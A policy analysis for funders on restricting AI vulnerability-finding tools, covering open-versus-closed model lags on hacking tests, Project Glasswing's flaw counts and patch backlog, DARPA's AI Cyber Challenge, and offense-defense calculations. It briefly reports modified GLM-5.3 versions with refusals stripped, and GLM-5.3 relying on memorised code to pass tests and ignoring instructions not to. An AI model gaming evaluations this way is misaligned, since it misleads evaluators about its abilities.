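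That 3.4 months is how long ago a closed model could do what the open model does now, but a funder needs to know how long open models will take to reach 60. The two periods are equal if open and closed models both improve steadily, but not if closed models have just made a large jump, as they did with Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index of general ability, so the figure reflects many skills unrelated to security.

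AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured hacking directly. It tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and almost seven months before it on The Last Ones. The institute concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse than that range suggests. On The Last Ones, it fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

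The newest estimates are for GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models on a mix of hacking tests, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the same model six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index. So the choice of tests alone can change the estimate by two or three months.

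| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Forecast of when many other companies will have models like Mythos Preview | 6–12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 on a mix of hacking tests | About 4 months |
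| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a hacking index | 6–7 months |

Anthropic's figure is the only forecast in the table, and it covers other companies, which might or might not put safeguards on their models. The forecast already looks too slow for at least one skill. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it has reasons to stress how dangerous they are, but CAISI's assessment points the same way.

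These lags can also end suddenly. When UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench in July, Kimi K3 didn't take full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. A funder reading that report would reasonably have concluded that attackers had no free tool for writing complete browser exploits, but about five weeks later they had one. The two sets of tests used different setups, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an increase from none to 50 is probably too large for that to explain.

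A model only months behind the leaders can still be much less capable, because the leaders are improving quickly. AISI put GLM-5.2 only months behind the strongest closed American models, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable" than them at hacking.

### AISLE's test of small open models

Some people think there was hardly any lag. In April 2026, days after the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. All eight models it tried spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and could run on a good laptop.

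AISLE gave the models the one function that contained the flaw and explained where that function's input came from, so they didn't have to search FreeBSD for the flaw. Mythos Preview had found it without that help.

A model that called every function vulnerable would also have got this right, so the result means little without a count of false alarms. To check for false alarms, AISLE showed the models a short piece of Java code that looked vulnerable but wasn't. Some small models judged it correctly, while some much larger ones didn't. AISLE also showed them the repaired FreeBSD function, and most wrongly said it was still vulnerable.

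False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole codebase than when it is tested on a single function known to contain a flaw. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 20% of the others would get a perfect score if tested only on a flawed function. On the whole program, it would produce 10,008 reports, and only about one in a thousand would be real.

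AISLE answers that the system around the model matters more than the model. Software can pick out the functions that handle outside input, run the model on each one, and test each reported flaw by trying to crash the program. This would remove most of the false alarms in the example. AISLE sells a system of this kind and doesn't make large models itself, so the argument suits its business, just as the opposite argument suits Anthropic's. It does have a good record with real software, and found all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one release in January 2026. That record supports the claim about systems but doesn't show that small open models would have been enough.

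For a funder, the result matters mainly for tools that review code someone has already picked out, such as a recent change to a program. Attackers may already have a free substitute for those tools. They will probably still need some time to match a tool that searches an entire operating system and proves what it finds.

### Arguments for and against withholding weights

If a project trains its own model, the funder has to decide whether the builder may publish the weights. The main argument against publication is that nobody can undo it, as Meta found with LLaMA. AISI points out that the developer also permanently gives up the controls that come with running its own service. Trained refusals may not last long. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, several developers had published modified versions.

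Defenders still have good reasons to want the weights. A hospital or a defence ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending its code to anyone, and can adapt the model to its own systems. It also doesn't have to worry that the developer will change the model or switch it off, which became a more persuasive reason after the US export order of June 2026. According to *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, the security company Hacktron tests open models partly because of export controls, and it also complains of hidden restrictions, where a closed model gets worse at security work and users can't tell why.

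Researchers can also inspect open weights, and some safety research is impossible without them. This is a weaker reason for an ordinary defender to want open weights. Weights are much harder to check than published program code, and having them doesn't let a hospital's IT department see what a model will do.

Open models are often cheaper too. AISI paid about $85 for each run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices would help both small defenders and attackers. Attackers could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs might not get them far because V4-Pro tended to stall early.

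Much of the disagreement is about timing. Publishing the weights of a model weaker than GLM-5.3 gives attackers very little, and defenders get all the benefits. Publishing a stronger one also ends every other developer's head start. A funder can't settle this with a general position for or against openness, because weights that would be dangerous to publish now may be harmless six months later.

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the ongoing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations using their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws but usually not to fix them and get the fixes to users, even for Firefox. According to Epoch AI, by late October GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases,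 at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Builders can publish a tool's code without publishing a model. The best example is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which was announced in August 2023 and held its final two years later. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source C and Java software without human help. Finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes.

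The organisers planted flaws in real programs. To score for finding one, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, which ruled out the kind of false alarm that AISLE's models produced. A patch had to remove the flaw and leave the program working. Patches earned more points than discoveries, so a team that neglected repairs would have done badly.

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of those. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Each of the seven finalists had already received $2 million in 2024. All seven later published their systems.

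Publishing the code was a reasonable choice. DARPA wanted to help the people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, and no vetting programme could have approved them one by one. The code also gave attackers limited help, because the systems relied heavily on language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those companies could still refuse requests or close accounts. Entrants also had to produce inputs that triggered flaws, not full exploits.

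Publishing the code was not enough to get people to use it. In *OSS-CRS*, a 2026 paper, members of Team Atlanta reported that all seven systems were largely unusable by anyone except their original teams, because each depended on the competition's cloud setup, which no longer existed. They may have overstated the problem a little, since Trail of Bits had released a version of its system that runs on a laptop. After adapting their own system to run locally, the Team Atlanta members used it to find ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. DARPA and a partner agency had also set aside $1.4 million to help teams integrate their systems into important software, compared with nearly $30 million for prizes. A funder copying this model might do well to spend a larger share of its budget on integration.

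No known attack seems to have used one of these systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same setup problems would have deterred attackers.

The riskier part of DARPA's decision was making publication a condition in 2023, before anyone knew how good the systems or the models would be. The code that the finalists released in 2025 runs on whatever model a user connects to it, which since August 2026 can be GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Published code can therefore become more dangerous without anyone changing it. This code would probably pass the access test even now, because so much of what it does is patching and other people have built similar systems since. But a funder starting today could make publication the default and leave the final decision until someone has tested the finished tool with the best open model available.

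### How to estimate a project's head start

The estimate starts with a description of what the tool does, precise enough that a tester could check whether a free model does it too. An example is "finds memory flaws in industrial controller software, without the source code, and confirms them on a test device." "Finds vulnerabilities" is too vague to test.

The funder then looks for the nearest public substitute, the best tool an attacker could use for that task without approval. In late 2026, this will often be GLM-5.3 or a successor, but it could also be a hosted model with weak safeguards or an ordinary free program. A foreign intelligence service, though, may have had its own version for some time, so defenders with a head start against criminals may not have one against states.

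#### Measuring the gap

The most useful comparison is between the tool and its substitute on the project's own task. In one such test by Hacktron, Pedhapati and colleagues ran the software that the company uses for its own security testing with eight different models in turn, and counted how many of 15 known flaws in a web application each model found. Only the model changed, so differences in the score came from the model. They concluded that open models were still slightly behind the best closed ones. The test covered a single small application, and Hacktron has a commercial interest in not depending on a few suppliers.

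They chose flaws whose repairs came out after the models' training data ended, and they cut off internet access. Both precautions matter, but a model may still work from memory. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. Testing on private code avoids the problem, and an applicant who works with a utility or a device maker may be able to get some.

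The funder should ask for the number of false alarms and the hours of expert help, along with the number of flaws found. The applicant should also test the free substitute model fairly. An applicant can exaggerate the head start by giving that model a poor setup or a single attempt, whereas an attacker would spend a week improving the setup and run the model 50 times.

#### Dating the end of the gap

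Once the funder knows the gap, the lag estimates give a rough idea of when it will close. For hacking tools, it seems reasonable to start with a range of four to seven months after a closed model first shows the ability. The funder could extend that to a year for tasks that open models can't do at all yet, especially long ones. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated network than on short tasks.

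A second method uses the length of the tasks that each model can finish. AISI estimates how long a task, measured in a human expert's time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. If the funded tool manages tasks of length *A* and the substitute manages length *B*, and the substitute's limit doubles every *d* months, then the gap will close in

*d* × log₂(*A* / *B*) months.

For example, a tool that handles eight-hour tasks is two doublings ahead of a substitute that handles two-hour tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could handle doubled every 8 months, which would make the gap 16 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would shorten the gap to a little over 9 months, and the next models then beat the revised trend. Open models may also improve at a different rate from the best models. The formula is therefore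 more useful for showing how wrong an estimate might be than for predicting a date.

Defenders' head start is shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because it begins only when they have the tool. Suppose a project builds on a closed model released in January, and a comparable open model follows four to seven months later, between May and August. If the project takes six months, defenders get the tool in July. Attackers may already have had the same ability for two months, and defenders are at best one month ahead. If the builders switch to a stronger model released in May, the open equivalent arrives between September and December, and defenders get a head start of two to five months. An applicant that can change models easily is therefore worth more than one that has tied its tool to a single model.

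This timing also affects how much to spend on preventing leaks. Suppose a substitute will arrive six months after defenders get the tool, and the access limit fails once every two years on average. Even if every leak were permanent, attackers would gain only about three weeks of early access on average, because there would usually be no leak before the substitute arrived. A tool that gives attackers something they couldn't otherwise get for five years needs much stronger protection.

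Any estimated date will need revising, probably about once a quarter and again whenever a strong open model comes out. The grant agreement can specify what happens when a substitute matches the restricted tool. Usually the builder should then open the tool to everyone, because the restriction no longer stops attackers but still keeps out defenders who failed the vetting or never applied.

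## Working out whether restricted access favours defenders

Defenders with a head start have to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs onto people's machines before attackers catch up. Whether a restricted tool leaves defenders better off depends on how much of this they finish and how much of their work also helps attackers.

### What theory predicts for a restricted tool

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2021) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. In their model of software flaws, both sides search the same program, and the attacker benefits only from flaws the defender missed. They found that more searching by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

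In a simplified model, each side independently has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can then use a share *p*(1 − *p*) of the flaws. Out of 100 flaws, that is 9 when *p* is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and about 1 when it is 99%. The two sides mostly find different flaws when they search little, but with enough searching the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

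On this model, a restricted tool should help defenders a great deal, because it improves only their search. If attackers find 20% of the flaws and defenders find 80%, attackers can use 4 out of every 100. They could use 16 if both sides found 20% or both found 80%.

The prediction depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only a share *q* of those flaws, attackers can use *p*(1 − *qp*) of all flaws. When *q* is one half or less, that share keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so extra searching by both sides never starts to favour the defender. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because two sides with similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws, and each repair will then block more attacks.

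Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find a good fix and spread it. Security researchers often favour publishing flaws because a software company can write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same is true of AI research, since some of the harms it enables have no such fix.

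Their reasoning supports restricting a tool when attackers couldn't soon get the capability elsewhere and when repairs spread slowly. There is a stronger case for restricting a tool that finds flaws in industrial controllers, whose owners may take years to install a patch, than one that finds flaws in web browsers.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours offence, then considers how AI might affect each. He concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

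Lohn also considers three levels of control over advanced AI. In the first, a few organisations hold the best models and restrict access. In the second, those organisations can turn away customers and record their activity, but there may be too many users to police, and some may go to a less scrupulous provider. In the third, models have spread so widely that nobody can restrict them. He points out that even in the first case, a better model may give no advantage if an inferior one is good enough for the task.

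One argument for defence on his list is that defenders outnumber attackers, and restricting a tool gives up part of that advantage by leaving most defenders out. Two of his arguments for offence are that defenders have more bureaucracy and need their systems to be reliable. Restricting access doesn't remove these disadvantages, since a bank, for example, still has to test a patch before installing it.

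### What Glasswing found

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, is the best public test of these predictions so far. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had in version 148 with an older Claude model.

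CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data comes from a limited survey of partners.

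That survey covered only 33 organisations (Punto Informatico, 2026). Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, so assuming that the other members found as many flaws each as those surveyed would give a multiplier of roughly five or six. They probably found fewer, since the organisations that used the model most would have had the most to report.

Punto Informatico also reports over 9,300 patches but doesn't explain which flaws they repair. If the figure includes patches for flaws of any severity, defenders had patched about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws. If it includes only patches for high or critical flaws, they had patched about 28% of those. Both percentages assume one patch per flaw, but a single patch can repair several. A funder who receives a figure like this from an applicant should ask what it counts before calculating a percentage from it.

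Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches.

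The open-source results are easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of them and a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary users can't reach the faulty code. The model also overrates severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%.

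Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the November ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. He counted 217 flaws as fixed, whereas Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. The two counts may cover different stages, since the ledger hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. Both are small beside the 37,966 candidate flaws, although humans haven't reviewed most of those and some will turn out to be false.

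### The patching bottleneck

The security mailing-list site Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's totals for 22 May, so readers can track the backlog. The totals cover open-source flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

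The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one nearly tripled. Over those five months, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported roughly 150. At that patching rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days. Some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may miss a few. The reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much, and some had asked the company to slow down.

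The first reason no longer explains much. The 90 days had ended by 20 August for every flaw that Anthropic reported before the May update. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports or marked them as duplicates, which would lower that percentage somewhat.

Anthropic also said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Presumably that average covers only flaws that have been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. An applicant's "average time to patch" can mislead in the same way, so a funder can instead ask what share of flaws were patched within 30, 90 and 180 days of being reported.

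Each repair involves several people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything. Companies that use the component must then include the new version in their own products, and users must install the updated products. The dashboard's count of patches doesn't cover those last two steps.

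Skipping the early steps leaves that work to maintainers. Anthropic has sent 3,225 open-source findings directly to them without independent checking, in some cases because they asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by 6 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low severity. One project is a small sample, but an unpaid maintainer who gets reports like these may reasonably stop reading them.

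Companies repair their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic sold to the public, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source programme by about the same date. The flaws may have differed a lot in difficulty and importance, so these counts don't show which model is better. But they suggest that a team using a publicly available model on code it controls can get more flaws repaired than a team that uses a stronger model and reports flaws to outside maintainers.

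### Attempts to speed up repairs

Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Participants can use the credits to write and test patches as well as to find vulnerabilities, so the 25-to-1 ratio of credits to donations understates how much went to repairs. Still, credits don't pay maintainers to review patches. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which shifts the balance of funding towards the work where delays occur.

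Maintainers of open-source projects can use Anthropic's free scanning service to request a scan and sort the results themselves, which avoids the wait for Anthropic's reviewers. The service suits a project with a few paid staff better than one with a single volunteer, who would instead have a backlog of results to sort alone.

Some changes take very little effort. Anthropic has allowed Glasswing partners to share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the software company Oracle has moved to monthly security patches. This change helps only customers who also install patches monthly.

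The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, following President Trump's June executive order. Otto (2026) describes it in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* as a way for the government and private companies to share information about AI cyber threats. Hale (2026) says in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* that it will also centralise the work of finding and fixing flaws.

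A clearinghouse could save maintainers time by merging duplicate reports and putting the most dangerous flaws first. Duplicates make up nearly a quarter of Anthropic's ledger, which covers only one company's reports. But sharing information doesn't provide more people to write patches. Some companies may also hesitate to send their flaws to a government whose agency kept EternalBlue secret for years. Before relying on Gold Eagle, a funder would want to know how many flaws it has helped to repair and who can read the reports of unrepaired ones.

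The companies in Otto's article, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called the present a "defenders' window" in an open letter in August. They asked for more money and hands-on help for critical infrastructure with small budgets. Many of them sell the tools this money would buy, but the request for hands-on help fits the evidence on delays.

### Calculating protected time

A planned head start has to be shortened for the chance that the access limit fails. Let *h* be the chance of failure in each month. The limit then survives through month *k* with probability (1 − *h*)ᵏ, and a six-month head start gives

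(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)⁶

expected protected months. With a 5% monthly failure rate, the answer is about 5.0 months. With 20%, it is about 3.0.

A rate of 5% a month comes to about 46% a year, near the top of the starting range suggested earlier for a new hosted tool. A rate of 20% a month comes to about 93% a year, which would be very bad even for a popular tool. The calculation also treats every failure as permanent, so it overstates the loss for a hosted tool whose builder notices leaks quickly.

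Defenders can't use all of a head start, because a flaw found in its last week won't be patched on many machines before it ends. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate and each repair takes the same number of months to reach users. The table shows how many months' worth of discoveries would be repaired before the restriction failed or the six months ended.

| Monthly failure rate | Expected protected months | With repairs taking one month | With repairs taking three months |
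|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A project with a 5% failure rate and three-month repairs gets 2.3 months of useful work. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would raise that to only 2.9 months, while cutting repair time to one month would raise it to 4.1. For a head start this short, funding repairs would probably do more good than funding tighter security, unless the access restriction is leaking badly.

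### Calculating the gain from repairs

Patches close openings for attackers, but they also reveal flaws that attackers didn't know about. The calculation below weighs these effects using illustrative inputs, which a funder should replace with figures for the project's own software.

A flaw that attackers know about counts as one opening if it is present on every machine, and as 0.4 of an opening if it is present on 40% of machines. Suppose a restricted tool finds 1,000 flaws, defenders patch 40% of them, and 60% of machines install each patch. Suppose also that attackers would have found 15% of the flaws without help.

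Defenders patch 400 flaws. Attackers would have found 60 of these anyway, and the patches remove them from 60% of machines. That closes 60 × 0.6 = 36 openings.

Attackers wouldn't have found the other 340. If they discover 10% of those from the patches, they gain 34 new flaws, which they can use against the 40% of machines without the update. That creates 34 × 0.4 = 13.6 openings.

The net gain is therefore 36 − 13.6 = 22.4 openings closed. It falls to zero if attackers learn about 26% of the other patched flaws instead of 10%. In the Firefox tests described earlier, Mythos Preview built full exploits from 8 of 18 patches, so a determined attacker with a strong model could exceed 26% for some software, but most attackers won't try every patch.

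The 600 flaws without a patch contribute nothing to the gain. Finding another 1,000 flaws and patching none of them would leave the gain at 22.4, whereas patching 80% of the original 1,000 would double it to 44.8. At the 12% patch rate from Anthropic's open-source dashboard, the gain falls to about 7. The gain rises when more machines install the updates, because this closes more of the old openings and leaves fewer machines exposed to the new ones. If 90% of machines updated, the net gain would be 50.6, and if fewer than about 36% did, it would be negative.

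Unpatched findings can do great harm if they leak. Attackers who stole the list of 600 would learn 510 flaws they wouldn't otherwise have found, all present on every machine. If they could use all 510, a 4.4% chance of theft would cancel the expected gain of 22.4. They probably couldn't use nearly that many. But when a project finds flaws much faster than anyone repairs them, the potential harm from a leak keeps growing, and protecting the list may matter as much as protecting the tool.

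The calculation so far compares the restricted tool with not building it. Under the access test, a funder also has to compare restricted access with open release. Suppose open release would let attackers find 60% of the flaws, but would bring in so many more defenders that together they would patch 80%. The other inputs stay the same.

| Situation | Openings for attackers |
|---|---|
| No tool | 150 |
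| Restricted tool, during the head start | 128 |
| Open release | 325 |
| Restricted tool, after attackers get a substitute, with no further repairs | 462 |

The restriction looks very good while it lasts. Once attackers have an equivalent tool, though, the restricted project leaves them with more openings than open release would have, because fewer defenders could make repairs. This is the "offensive overhang" that IAPS warned about. To beat open release in the long run, a restricted project has to use its head start to catch up on repairs, or admit more defenders before the head start ends.

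### How often attackers would find the same flaws

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers would have found 15% of the flaws anyway. This figure is the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that someone else finds independently within a given time.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

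Herr and colleagues mostly counted cases where several people reported the same flaw in software that many researchers examine, whereas Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that somebody had chosen to keep secret, perhaps because they were hard to find. Neither study could include flaws that attackers had found and never revealed.

With the other inputs unchanged, and *r* as the rediscovery rate, the net gain is 256*r* − 16 openings.

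| Rediscovery rate | Net openings closed |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | −1.4 |
| 15% (lower estimate from Herr and colleagues) | 22.4 |
| 20% (upper estimate from Herr and colleagues) | 35.2 |
| 50% (hypothetical, with strong AI on both sides) | 112 |

The gain disappears below a rate of about 6%. At RAND's estimate, the project would therefore do very slightly more harm than good, because it would mostly fix flaws that nobody was going to find, and its patches would alert attackers to those flaws. This is a reason to focus on flaws that attackers are likely to find, such as those in code that handles messages from the internet.

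Both estimates predate models that can search whole programs, and the true rediscovery rate is probably higher now. Duplicates of Anthropic's own findings make up 23% of its ledger, which suggests that repeated searches with similar models often find the same flaw. Some duplicates may be a single flaw that crashed a program in two places, so 23% isn't a rediscovery rate. VulnCheck also describes a flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

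A higher rediscovery rate increases both the value of each repair and the danger of delaying it. If attackers will find half of the flaws once they have a substitute for the restricted tool, defenders gain a lot from the patches that users have installed by then. Leaving the other known flaws unpatched for six months gives attackers time to catch up.

### What would show a real shift

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether a restricted tool has made anyone safer. A better measure is the rate of successful attacks on software the tool covered, compared with the rate for similar software it didn't cover.

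Garrity says attackers are exploiting almost none of the publicly catalogued flaws from Anthropic's programme. That could mean defenders patched them in time, or that attackers were never interested. VulnCheck reports that attackers exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. Anthropic's findings had 230 entries in the main public catalogue by November, so we would expect attackers to exploit only two or three of them even if the programme had no effect. Any effect on so small a number would be very hard to detect.

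Some evidence suggests that attackers have also started to benefit from AI. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* says that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. This first case doesn't show how common such attacks are, or whether restricting the strongest models has delayed others like it.

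The time between a patch and the first attack would be more informative. Patch Day Alert (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's average of minus seven days, which means that attacks began a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull the average down that far, so the median would be more useful. Installing patches faster can't prevent attacks that begin before the patch, so if these are common, finding flaws early becomes more valuable. A restricted tool for finding flaws could then be worth more than its slow record of repairs suggests.

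Another useful measure is the number of exploited flaws that defenders had already found. Anthropic's ledger makes this possible, because each hash has a date. Whenever attackers exploit a flaw in software that Anthropic scanned, researchers could check whether it was already in the ledger:

- If Anthropic had found it and users had a patch available, the failure was in installing updates.
- If Anthropic had found it but nobody had patched it, defenders had wasted their head start.
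- If it wasn't in the ledger, the model had missed it, or Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the finding.

A funder could require an applicant to keep a similar record. It costs almost nothing, and after a year or two it would show which part of the project needed more money.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between restricted access to Mythos-class models and what would have happened over the same period without the restriction. Mozilla's results for the two Firefox versions come from different models and code, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The results give some evidence of how useful a better model is, but they don't show whether keeping it from others helps. Comparing attacks before and after Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August might help, but many other things changed in those months, including the number of patches.

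A funder could arrange a better comparison within its own projects. If an applicant plans to scan 200 open-source programs over a year, the funder can ask it to scan them in random order within groups of similar programs. For the first six months, the programs at the end of the list would show what happens without the tool. Since attackers exploit so few flaws, a single project probably wouldn't record enough attacks to settle the question. But the applicant could measure how many serious flaws other researchers report in each group, how quickly users get fixes, and how many findings remain unpatched. The applicant should deal with any flaw that seems immediately dangerous ahead of its turn, even if that weakens the experiment.

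## Applying the test to biological tools

Biological defence also has dual-use tools. A model that predicts how a virus might change could help researchers prepare a vaccine early, or help someone else make the virus more dangerous. A funder can apply the access test to such a model much as it would to a flaw-finder, but the numbers will be very different.

The biggest difference is how long a defence takes to reach people. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from the choice of a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have vaccines against new threats ready within 100 days.

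A six-month head start is long enough to patch a browser many times, but too short to finish a vaccine that takes 11 months to develop. Suppose instead that the head start lasts two years and the access limit has a 5% chance of failing each month. By the earlier calculation of protected time, about 5.3 months' worth of discoveries would become finished vaccines before attackers caught up. Cutting the monthly failure rate to 1% would raise that to 10.9 months, and cutting development time to three months would raise it to 10.7. Tighter security added much less than faster repairs in the software example, but both are worth paying for when the defence is slow to develop.

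Some biological tools are slow, but a company that screens DNA orders can update its software almost as quickly as a browser maker can. Outbreak detection is in between, because a warning can go out within a day but hospitals need longer to act on it.

### Restricted models

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. At first only approved organisations in the United States could use it, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Since 11 September, eligible organisations in other countries have been able to apply too. Buying a subscription doesn't give a customer access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

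The restriction on GPT-Rosalind may withhold less capability than it seems to. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of the 11 kinds of research task in LABBench2. OpenAI also gives everyone a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. A funder would want to know whether the restricted model is better at the tasks an attacker needs, which an overall score can't show.

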